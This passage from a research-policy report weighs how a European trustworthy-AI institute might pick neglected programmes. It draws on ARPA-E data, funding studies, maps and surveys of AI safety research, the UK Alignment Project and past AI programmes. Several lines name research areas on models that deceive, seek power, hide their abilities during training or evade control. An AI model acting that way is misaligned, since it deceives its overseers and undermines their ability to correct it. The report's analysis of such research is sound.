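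Projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others in the short term. They were 5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, 3 points more likely to produce a patent application and 3 points more likely to attract investors, partners or customers. All three differences could easily be due to chance. With only 165 projects, the true difference for publications could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 9 points better. The projects funded despite low scores did worse on some measures when the researchers defined them by their lowest score instead of their average.

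The study cannot show that directors choose better than reviewers, because nobody knows how the well-scored proposals that directors rejected would have performed. Kearney also works as an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies, as the paper discloses. Still, the study weakens one objection to giving directors so much freedom, which is that the projects they favour would be obviously worse.

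This evidence is about choosing projects within a programme. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.3 million. If the 2024 plan for Europe were split equally among ten programmes, each would cost about 100 times as much as ARPA-E's whole battery programme. The institute's hardest choice would come earlier, when it decides which programmes to start. The ARPA-E data do not cover programmes the agency considered and rejected, so they cannot show how well the agency chooses programmes.

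The agency does have a habit of criticism. Directors pitch programme ideas to colleagues, who look for weaknesses in them, and several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was no challenge at all. *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the agency's staff as accountable for taking the right amount of risk, which does not mean trying something "for the heck of it".

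Such debates work best among people who think differently. ARPA-E recruits directors mainly by word of mouth. Of the 32 directors the National Academies studied, 29 were men, although their careers were split fairly evenly among academia, industry and both. A trustworthiness institute that asked its directors to recommend their successors could end up with a staff who all believe in the same approach.

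### Changing projects and ending them

The National Academies note that US law lets ARPA-E's directors depart from review scores and obliges them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Directors meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important ones and may not recover. They rated projects green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%.

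ARPA-E rarely ended a project early. In early 2014 its acting director said that it had terminated 18 of 362 projects, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. The National Academies later counted 25 terminations. Their report gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the termination rate is either 6% or 11%.

That rate is much lower than the 45% in the earlier calculation of what review points are worth, where the savings could fund five more programmes. If the institute stopped only 10% of its programmes, after they had spent a fifth of their budgets, the savings from ten programmes would not quite pay for an eleventh. An institute that plans its budget around early stopping should not assume that its directors will stop programmes often.

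The low rate may be reasonable, since projects in trouble often recovered. Of the projects rated red, 29% were yellow a quarter later and 5% were green. At these rates, a red project that continued for a year would have a 74% chance of a better rating. But directors also added or removed milestones in at least 45% of projects, so some teams may have recovered because their targets became easier. The director who chose a project also rates it, and may be slow to admit a mistake. The institute could ask someone else to do the rating, or at least keep the original milestones on file with the revised ones.

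Most changes to projects stopped short of termination. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff cut the weaker projects, although the cuts may also have disrupted the work.

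Fixed terms for directors cause a practical problem for longer research. Even at ARPA-E, where projects typically last two to three years, 70% had at least one change of director, though the National Academies found no sign that these changes harmed the projects. The blueprint's programmes would run for five to seven years, so if the institute copied ARPA-E's three-year terms, no director would still be there at the end to answer for the results they had promised. The institute should therefore appoint directors for as long as their programmes last, or at least until the decisive review.

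### The search for white space

The blueprint's third rule has a precedent in American law. Congress told ARPA-E to work in areas that industry is unlikely to enter by itself because of technical and financial uncertainty. The draft mission for ARPA-H, the American health agency, similarly limited it to breakthroughs that traditional research or commercial activity "cannot readily" accomplish, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*.

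ARPA-E looks for what it calls "white space", meaning technical ideas that hardly anyone has explored and gaps that other funding programmes have left. The start-ups it funded in its first year reflect this approach. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, found that nine of the 25 (36%) worked on energy storage, compared with 6% of all American clean-technology start-ups. Only one worked on solar panels, compared with a fifth of all such start-ups. A larger office in the same government department, which plans its funding around existing technologies, backed eight solar companies that year.

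So the search did lead ARPA-E to different technologies. It is harder to say whether private investors would have paid for the work anyway, because more than half of the 25 companies had already raised venture capital. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that investors who liked a company may still have refused to fund its riskiest project. They cite a US Government Accountability Office report in which investment firms said they generally do not fund projects based on unproven technologies. One public company said its management required a return of at least 20% a year, which ARPA-E projects would not meet.

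A trustworthiness institute could apply the same distinction. It could fund a project in a company or field that already attracts private money, provided that the project would not happen without public funding. But applicants have a strong incentive to claim this, so the institute should ask for evidence, such as a refusal from investors or an internal budget that leaves the work out.

### What became of the start-ups

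Goldstein and colleagues also followed the 25 companies after their awards, comparing them with rejected applicants and other clean-technology start-ups (1,287 companies in all) and adjusting for age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. The first two rows of the table describe the companies before the awards. The other rows compare each group's later results with those of similar start-ups that had not applied to ARPA-E.

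| | Funded by ARPA-E | Rejected by ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Had filed a patent before 2010 | 56% | 38% |
| Had raised venture capital before 2010 | 56% | 18% |
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | No clear difference | About a tenth as much |
| Still in business, sold or publicly listed by 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |

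The patent result is fairly solid for such a small group, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times as many patents. The venture capital result is less certain. The data are consistent with funded companies raising anything from 30% less than similar start-ups to five times as much, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

The funded companies may have done better than the rejected ones because the money and the directors' help made them more inventive, or because the agency picked companies that would have done well anyway. In the second case, the agency's additional impact could be close to zero. The table shows that the funded companies were already stronger in 2010. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for that, but they could not adjust for qualities that only the directors saw. They acknowledge that only random assignment of awards could separate the two explanations.

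ARPA-E objects that the study leaves out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency funded (Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*). The comparison with rejected applicants is also incomplete, because it includes only those whom ARPA-E had publicly encouraged and who had agreed to appear on its website. They accounted for 18% of rejected applications.

The companies in the study produced more inventions than their peers but did not clearly do better as businesses. The researchers think the companies may have needed help with demonstration projects, or public customers. DARPA has an advantage because the US armed forces can buy what it develops. Successful research on trustworthy AI might face the same problem as the companies, since a method that proves a medical model safe would also need a buyer. The institute should therefore talk to hospitals and regulators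 while a programme is still running.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research funder, gives scientists far more freedom than ARPA-E does. In the 1990s it funded leading biologists for five years at a time (now seven) and let them change direction as they liked. The first review was lenient, and the institute phased out funding for scientists it did not renew instead of ending it at once. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

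In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. They estimate that a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than any of their earlier work. The researchers treat these flops as a sign of greater risk-taking, but total output rose by about as much, so flops did not become a larger share of it.

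These effects are large, but the design of the grant may not explain all of them. Hughes appointments also bring more money and prestige, and the institute is very good at spotting talent. The researchers matched the two groups on their records up to that point, but could not account for promise that was visible to a selection committee and absent from a publication list.

ARPA-E seems to do the opposite, with quarterly ratings and the threat of termination. The National Academies cite a theory by Manso that strict rules for ending projects suit small improvements to known technologies, while exploring new ones requires patience and tolerance of failure. In practice the two funders differ less than this suggests, because ARPA-E changes far more projects than it ends. They differ mainly in who sets the goal. ARPA-E's directors define a target and look for teams to reach it, while the Hughes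 institute relies on its scientists to find their own problems. The blueprint's foundational programmes could use both methods. ARPA-style management makes sense where a director can state a measurable target, but five years of secure funding for a few excellent people may work better where researchers do not yet know what to measure.

The European Research Council (ERC), a large funder that the EU set up in 2007, has a similar ambition. It supports "high-risk/high-gain" research with long and generous grants, but leaves the selection to panels of scientists. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, published in 2022, Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan examined whether these panels favour risk, using the novelty of applicants' earlier publications as a sign of willingness to take risks. Applicants with a history of novel research were less likely than others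 to win a grant, especially early in their careers. This was true even among applicants who had already written some of the most cited papers in their field.

Winning a grant did not make senior scientists' work more novel. Early-career winners later did more novel work than applicants rejected in the final round, but this was partly because the rejected applicants became more cautious. The study measures applicants' past papers, not their proposals, so a panel could have funded a bold proposal from a scientist with a conventional record. But it strongly suggests that a funder cannot get risky research just by asking its panels for it. RAISE and any successor would need to change who selects proposals, or how they are selected, as well as the wording of their calls.

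### What it costs to move researchers

A programme in a neglected area has few specialists to hire, so most of its researchers will come from other fields. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He looked at who applied when the NIH offered funding for a particular topic, and how far that topic was from their earlier work. He found that even a small change of topic requires a lot of money, but the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

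Researchers who move further from their earlier work also tend to produce new work with less impact. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025 by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, found this in an analysis of millions of papers and patents. It measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier ones. The penalty appeared in nearly every field, for scientists at all career stages and for teams as well as individuals, and it has grown over the past five decades.

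Scientists may change fields because their old work was going badly, in which case the move itself would not have caused the penalty. The researchers therefore also studied sudden events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, that pushed or pulled people into new areas, and again found a substantial penalty. Their main measure is citations, though, and an institute might accept a rarely cited paper if it solved a problem nobody else was working on.

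The penalty can change which programme looks best. In the earlier comparison, the institute had a 10% chance of success in a neglected area where others had a 2% chance, so its additional impact was 0.098 times the value of the result. If newcomers' inexperience reduced the institute's chance to 6%, its additional impact would fall to 0.059 times that value, slightly less than in the very crowded area. An estimate for a neglected area should therefore be based on the team the institute can actually hire.

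The institute can limit how far researchers have to move from their current fields. For example, a programme on specifications for AI could recruit people who already write specifications for aircraft software and pair them with researchers who know large models. It could also train doctoral students, who have no earlier field to leave, but the institute would have to start training them years before the programme needs them.

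### What the famous successes leave out

DARPA helped create the internet and the Global Positioning System, each worth far more than the agency has ever spent. Supporters of the ARPA model usually cite these two cases, but they are remembered because they succeeded, so they are of little use in estimating how often an agency succeeds. Relying on them is an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that survived.

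Suppose one agency funds 1,000 projects and 1% of them transform their field, while another funds 100 and 5% do. The first will have ten famous successes and the second five. A history of the two agencies would make the first look twice as good, although its projects were a fifth as likely to succeed. To compare them fairly, a historian would need the number of projects, their costs and the goals each agency set beforehand.

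Even with a count of failures, judging what the agency added would require estimating what would have happened without it. The ARPANET, the precursor of the internet, started running in 1969 and sent data in small packets, a method that Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each worked out earlier that decade. Someone would probably have built a large network of this kind without ARPA, though perhaps years later and in a less open form. The agency's additional impact was the value of getting the network earlier and in the form it took, which may be enormous but is less than the value of the internet.

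ARPA-E's record is better than DARPA's in this respect because it includes ordinary projects and rejected applicants. Of the 165 completed projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied, 75% had produced a publication, a patent application or some market interest, and 8% had produced all three. These figures cannot confirm or refute the blueprint's illustrative 10% success rate, because a project can achieve these outcomes without transforming the energy system. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the agency was making progress towards its goals but was too young and too small to have reached them.

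A new institute could keep better records from its first day. It would have to write down each programme's goals, keep rejected proposals and their scores, and check every few years what happened to both the funded and the rejected proposals. If it also chose by lottery among small projects that its directors rated equally, it could begin to separate the effect of its funding from its skill at choosing projects.

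## Surveys and maps: which trustworthiness problems are neglected

An institute that wants additional impact has to find out who else is working on a problem. It can count papers, researchers or grants, or ask experts where more money would help. These methods can correct a funder's guess at the probability used in the formula for additional impact, but they don't give the probability itself.

### What AI companies had published by 2024

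Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating the companies' work. They drew up eleven research categories from existing agendas and conversations with experts. They then searched the companies' websites and a public preprint archive for papers from January 2022 to July 2024, and placed each of the 80 papers they found in the one category that fitted best.

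To judge how the numbers might change, they also asked whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Make better use of human judgements in training | 31 | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | 19 | Stays high |
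| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they have learned | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with proofs | 2 | Stays low |
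| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with deliberate flaws to study the flaws | 1 | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Stays low |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it pursues the wrong goals | 0 | Grows somewhat |

The first four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. Training with human feedback is the best example of research that companies have their own incentive to fund. It began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Safety by design, by contrast, does not improve current products and attracts little public attention, and regulators cannot demand it until somebody shows that it works.

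For an institute whose programmes run for five to seven years, the last column is more useful than the counts because it is about the future, but it is also less certain. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, although all three companies were founded partly out of concern about the risks of AI. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history may explain this better than any commercial incentive.

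### What a count of papers misses

Companies do not publish all their research. Publishing a safety method helps competitors if the method also makes models more capable, and a paper on defending a model may help attackers. Delaney and colleagues think the risk of helping attackers makes robustness research especially likely to stay secret. The institute could ask companies in confidence about unpublished work, but a company that wants a public body to pay for the research has a reason to understate its own efforts.

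The search can also miss papers that companies did publish. Google DeepMind built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, and has a team for game theory and interactions between AI systems. None of this work appears in the count, because the papers had a first author from elsewhere, were not on the company's website or lacked the right words in their titles. The search therefore counted zero papers on multi-agent safety, although some relevant work clearly existed. The counting is also error-prone. A bug in the researchers' code left relevant papers out of the first version, and the corrected report still gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another.

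The choice of categories also affects which areas look neglected. "Enhancing human feedback" looks like the most crowded area, but it includes debate, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Debate was still far from practical use in 2024, and the researchers expected companies to concentrate on techniques that pay off sooner. A funder who excluded the whole category would miss this neglected problem. "Model organisms" had only one paper, so moving one more into it would double its count.

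A count also gives every paper the same weight, whether it reports a major experiment or a minor refinement, and it doesn't show whether the right people are doing the work. Companies have good reason to study safety evaluations, but they also have reason to design tests that their own models will pass, so the neglected part of such a field is independent work. Because of this conflict of interest, Delaney and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them.

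Finally, the map covers only three companies. It includes both multi-agent safety and control because researchers in academia and civil society had already begun to explore them. The blueprint's rule requires that academia also be unlikely to do the work, so an institute would need a similar count for universities before calling either area neglected.

### What experts consider promising

The same think tank followed the map with a survey. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 narrow research areas, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit organisations. Each person chose the broad fields they knew and rated the areas within them on two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

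- *Importance*: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that at least three people had rated on both statements.

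Practical testing scored highest. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first with 21.25, followed by testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (20.22) and testing for deception and similar behaviour (20.19). Mathematical research on why neural networks learn came last, with scores between 4.67 and 6.67.

These ranks are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, it would have dropped from first place to joint fourth. The other 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. They include everything the survey listed under privacy, fairness and accountability, so their absence from the ranking reflects who replied and is not evidence that they matter less.

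Experts may also favour their own fields. The researchers mainly invited people who had written important papers in the areas they were asked about, and because the replies were anonymous, nobody could check for bias afterwards. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements, which could reflect real opportunities or loyalty to their own work. Loyalty cannot explain everything, though, because the three people who chose to rate research on how training algorithms find good solutions gave it an average of only 2 for importance. An institute running its own survey could ask experts to name their field and compare their ratings with those of people in neighbouring fields.

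For a large institute, the definitions matter more than the bias. Ten million dollars is far less than the cost of any programme in the 2024 plan, so problems that need a big, long effort score lower in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues list several such cases separately, most of them in security. For example, controlling access to a model's internal parameters scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. Ranked by importance alone, it would be joint third. A large public body could fill this kind of gap.

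The threshold for harm also leaves out some problems that are part of trustworthy AI. Uncertainty quantification, which estimates how likely a model is to be wrong, ranked only 35th, perhaps partly because most such errors harm one person at a time.

The survey's main limitation is that it did not measure neglect. An area can score highly for promise while several companies are already working on it, so the survey is most useful when read alongside the map. Multi-agent safety stands out on both, because the search found no papers on it from the companies and experts ranked two of its areas seventh and eighth. Even allowing for the work the search missed, it has a better claim to be important and neglected than most of the examples in the blueprint, which do not include it.

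Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a newer ranking that covers only AI security, ranks priorities separately by importance and cost-effectiveness instead of multiplying the two, and the resulting lists are rather different. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. This supports the idea that large funders should look beyond the top of a list made for small grants, though Irregular is a company in the field and could benefit if others adopt its priorities.

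### A public funder's own list: the Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on problems it considers neglected. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays outside researchers to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". The agenda reflects the opinion of one group of specialists, but it is more specific than either the map or the survey.

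Many of UK AISI's topics call for people from other fields. *Computational Complexity Theory* is about proving when a person or a weaker AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one, and proving that some methods cannot work. *Learning Theory* is about why a model that does well in training may act unsafely in a different setting. *Cognitive Science* covers systematic mistakes by the people whose judgements train the models, and *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers the incentives of AI systems that act strategically. Two more topics concern measurement. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* covers tests for tasks that people cannot easily check, and *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* includes the problem of models that hide their abilities during training.

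Several of these topics are theoretical, although the experts in the 2025 survey mostly preferred practical testing. The two can be reconciled because the experts were judging which work would reduce severe harm and show progress within two years, while AISI was looking for work that others undervalue. If most experts prefer practical testing, good theoretical proposals may well be short of money.

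The programme began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries, so about one application in thirteen succeeded. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

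UK AISI assessed the first applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then worked with its staff to improve their plans and budgets, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI considered neglect earlier, when it chose the topics, and did not make it one of the five criteria. This is sensible because a reviewer reading one proposal cannot see how many other people are working on the problem. But a project on a neglected topic can still duplicate someone else's work, so the institute should check both the topic and the project.

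UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) also scheduled the first-stage decisions just one week after the application deadline. With so many applications, reviewers who kept to this schedule would have had little time to consider an unfamiliar idea, and the experiments described earlier suggest that very novel proposals would fare worse.

The number of applications is some evidence of neglect, because it suggests that money was scarcer than researchers willing to do the work. However, applicants adapt their proposals to whatever a funder wants, and the rejected proposals may have been weak. Another sign of neglect is that AI companies helped to pay. The supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", which is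 close to the earlier argument about correlated failure. OpenAI is one of the companies whose assumptions an independent institute would test.

### Four of the blueprint's examples

The blueprint's examples of possible research include interpretability, verifiable architectures, reliable reasoning and hardware-based oversight. The table shows how experts in the 2025 survey rated the areas closest to these.

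| Area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 12 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Confidential computing (protecting data and models while chips process them) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
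| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 49 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Analysing a model's internal features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

**Interpretability** as a whole is not neglected. It was the second-largest category in the map, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to stay interested because understanding a model helps them improve it. Universities can also contribute, since much of the work does not need the largest models. Within the field, the experts surveyed ranked work on whether interpretability methods can be trusted 13th, and agreed about it more closely than about almost any other area. They ranked the search for features and circuits (the parts of a network that represent a concept or carry out a step) 60th, and disagreed strongly about it.

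UK AISI's *Interpretability* also points to a gap here, calling for ways to tell when a model is lying and for arguments that a method developed on current models will work on future ones. A programme that tests other people's interpretability methods would therefore meet the rule of additional impact more easily than one that develops new methods alongside Anthropic. It would also benefit from independence, for the same reason that safety evaluations do.

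**Verifiable architectures** are AI systems built so that mathematicians can prove things about their behaviour. The companies had written only two papers on safety by design and had little reason to write more. But the area ranked only 45th. The size of the grant in the survey does not explain the low rank, because the area would rise only to 41st if ranked by importance alone.

The experts disagreed more about this area than about any other. The variance of its tractability ratings was 2.97, while an even split between ratings of 1 and 5 would give about 4. With only twelve raters, the score for promise has a standard error of roughly 2.5, so the area could plausibly rank anywhere between 24th and 61st. Such disagreement is a reason to look for the assumption on which the experts differ and test it cheaply before funding a full programme.

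Some evidence also suggests that part of the wider field is neglected for a reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that long promoted mathematical theories of agency as a route to safe AI, has moved away from them because it doubts they will produce results in time. But ARIA's £59 million for formal verification is more than twice the budget of the whole Alignment Project. Companies may neglect the area, but public funders no longer do, so a European institute would have to show what it could add.

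**Reliable reasoning** is harder to place because the map has no category for it. The nearest is honest AI, which includes research on whether a model's written reasoning is what led to its answer. Companies published only three papers in that category, but this is weak evidence of neglect. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more of this work, and perhaps keep it secret, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Reasoning ranks 12th in the 2025 survey, with the highest possible score for importance, but only three people scored it.

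An institute should leave general improvements in model reasoning to companies. A test that outsiders could use to judge when to trust a model's written reasoning is a better candidate for funding, because no single company would get most of the benefit.

**Hardware-based oversight** would build features into AI chips that let outsiders check how people use the chips. The map did not cover it, so there is no count of company papers on it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues for such features, but its *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* describes them as unproven, with no complete solution available. It also warns that attackers might bypass them, or that privacy concerns might make the chips unusable for cautious buyers.

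Chip makers have little reason to develop these features unless governments require them, so the area is likely to stay neglected. Success would also be less valuable, because an oversight chip achieves little unless an international agreement requires its use. Europe starts from a weak position too, since by CFG's own account it lacks a concentration of people who design AI chips, and most of the major designers are in the US and the UK. Others are therefore unlikely to succeed, but the institute may be unlikely to succeed as well.

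Confidential computing looks like a stronger candidate. It ranked 23rd in the survey, with a high importance rating, and Irregular gives its wide adoption as an example of the deep technical research that the most important priorities require. Buyers also have a use for it even without a treaty, because it can keep medical records and valuable models secret while a computer processes them. That demand makes companies more likely to fund the work, so the institute would have to find the parts they don't fund.

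### How quickly the answer changes

Control shows how quickly a neglected area can attract support. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about it, from the non-profit Redwood Research, and found none by the three companies. They predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. By May 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach, several philanthropic funders were supporting Redwood's work, and control ranked 15th in the survey. Within a year, a funder relying on the map's count of zero company papers would have had an outdated view of how neglected control was. But the early supporters probably had considerable additional impact, because they paid for the demonstration that persuaded others.

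Companies have also become more active in fields that were already crowded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Researchers also improved the training that helps models resist attacks, but skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past the safeguards about half the time. Robustness therefore remains unsolved even though the field is crowded, so a programme with a different method could still have additional impact.

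Anthropic is still doing its own interpretability research, and published another paper, by Gurnee and colleagues, in July 2026. In August it published a paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues on automated alignment researchers (AI systems that do alignment research). Delaney and colleagues had expected such systems to take over more of the work, and thought companies were especially well placed to use them because of their access to their own unreleased models. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

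If automated researchers become reliable, the number of specialists in a field will be a poor guide to how neglected it is. A company could enter an empty field without first hiring or training anyone, and the chance that others solve a problem could rise within months. This would probably happen first where a computer can check the results, as with many mathematical proofs and experiments on small models. It should take longer where researchers have no agreed measure of success, or need hospital patients or physical chips. An institute choosing programmes now should give some weight to how soon each problem could be automated. It could also use automated researchers itself, but only if it has access to models as good as the companies'.

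Research areas can also become more neglected. When the UK government announced the first Alignment Project grants in February 2026, it planned a second round for the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who moved into the project's topics may now need another funder, and an institute could support them without paying for them to change fields again.

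A programme director should therefore estimate how neglected an area will be when the results arrive in five to seven years, and write down what would change the estimate. For a programme on interpretability methods, the estimate might change if a company opened its models to independent testers. At each review point, the institute could count recent papers and grants again, and move money away from any part of the problem that others have solved.

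## Case histories: earlier public bets on AI and brain research

Governments have made much larger bets on AI and brain research than ARPA-E's small projects, which can teach an institute little about choosing whole programmes. Three of the four cases below were that large, and the fourth, Explainable AI, is the closest in subject to trustworthy AI.

| Programme | Years | Goal | Approaches backed |
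|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | Computers that reason with large stores of knowledge | One: logical inference on parallel machines |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | Many technologies, designed to work together |
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–2023 | A computer simulation of the human brain | One central method at first, more after 2015 |
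| Explainable AI (US) | 2017–2021 | AI systems whose decisions users can understand | Several strategies, spread over about a dozen teams |

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to build computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. It chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Given a rule that penicillin is dangerous for people who are allergic to it and a record that a patient is allergic, the machine concludes that penicillin is dangerous for that patient. Searching thousands of rules is slow, so the new computers would have many processors working in parallel.

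This was a sensible choice in 1982. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were then the most commercially promising form of AI. Haridi and Sundström recall in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that people expected demand for such applications to grow during the 1990s.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a similar sum in yen but only $320 million, apparently because it uses a different exchange rate. It also puts the project's yearly spending at less than 1% of the electronics and communications equipment industry's spending on research and development.

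MITI set up a central institute, ICOT, with staff from the computer manufacturers. ICOT built several different parallel machines, but the variety gave little protection against them all failing together because ICOT designed every one for logic programming. If buyers did not want special computers for logical reasoning, none would sell.

By 1991 the project had not reached its more ambitious goals, such as a computer that could hold a casual conversation. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that general-purpose workstations were overtaking the special machines. The special hardware also hurt the research, because scientists elsewhere could not run ICOT's software. Haridi and Sundström think the project missed valuable early criticism as a result. ICOT gave some machines to other research organisations, which made little effective use of them.

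ICOT remedied this only at the end. It announced in 1992 that it would release its software free of charge, and a two-year follow-on project adapted its programming language to ordinary computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. The institute closed in March 1995.

Some of the experts who evaluated the project defended it. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for achieving large gains through parallel processing. Bibel's field was automated logical reasoning, so he had more reason than a computer buyer to value the first result. The second result, on parallel processing, has lasted better. MITI was right about parallel computing but wrong about how people would use it. Today's AI runs on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel to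 run neural networks rather than to draw logical inferences.

The project also led the US, Britain and Sweden to start programmes or institutes, and three European computer companies founded a joint research centre in Munich. Juijn and colleagues criticise companies for copying one another, but public funders did much the same in the 1980s. A European institute that chose its programmes to match American or Chinese ones would repeat the pattern.

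### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Department of Defense spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman published its standard history in 2002. DARPA planned to advance several layers of technology together. Better chips would allow faster parallel computers, which would run AI software for vision, speech and reasoning, and that software would control military systems. The three main applications were a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

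Roland and Shiman describe a disagreement over how to win support for the plan. Robert Kahn, its main architect, wanted to develop the underlying technology and let applications follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that Congress would understand and pay for. Cooper largely got his way, so DARPA committed to specific machines before anyone knew whether the software for them was possible.

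The initiative funded far more approaches than Japan's project did, but many of them depended on each other. If an application needs four layers of technology and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all four are ready is only 24%, and each extra layer would lower it further. Adding rival approaches raises the chance of success. The blueprint's four focus areas would build on each other in a similar way, so the institute's leadership should make sure that an applied programme can still succeed if the work it builds on is late.

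By the late 1980s it was clear that the initiative would not produce the promised machine intelligence. Insiders complained of poor communication and of technologies that did not fit together. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut AI spending deeply because he thought other technologies were more promising. His decision shows that a new manager at an ARPA-type agency, with no stake in earlier choices, can stop failing work quickly but can also end research that needs another decade.

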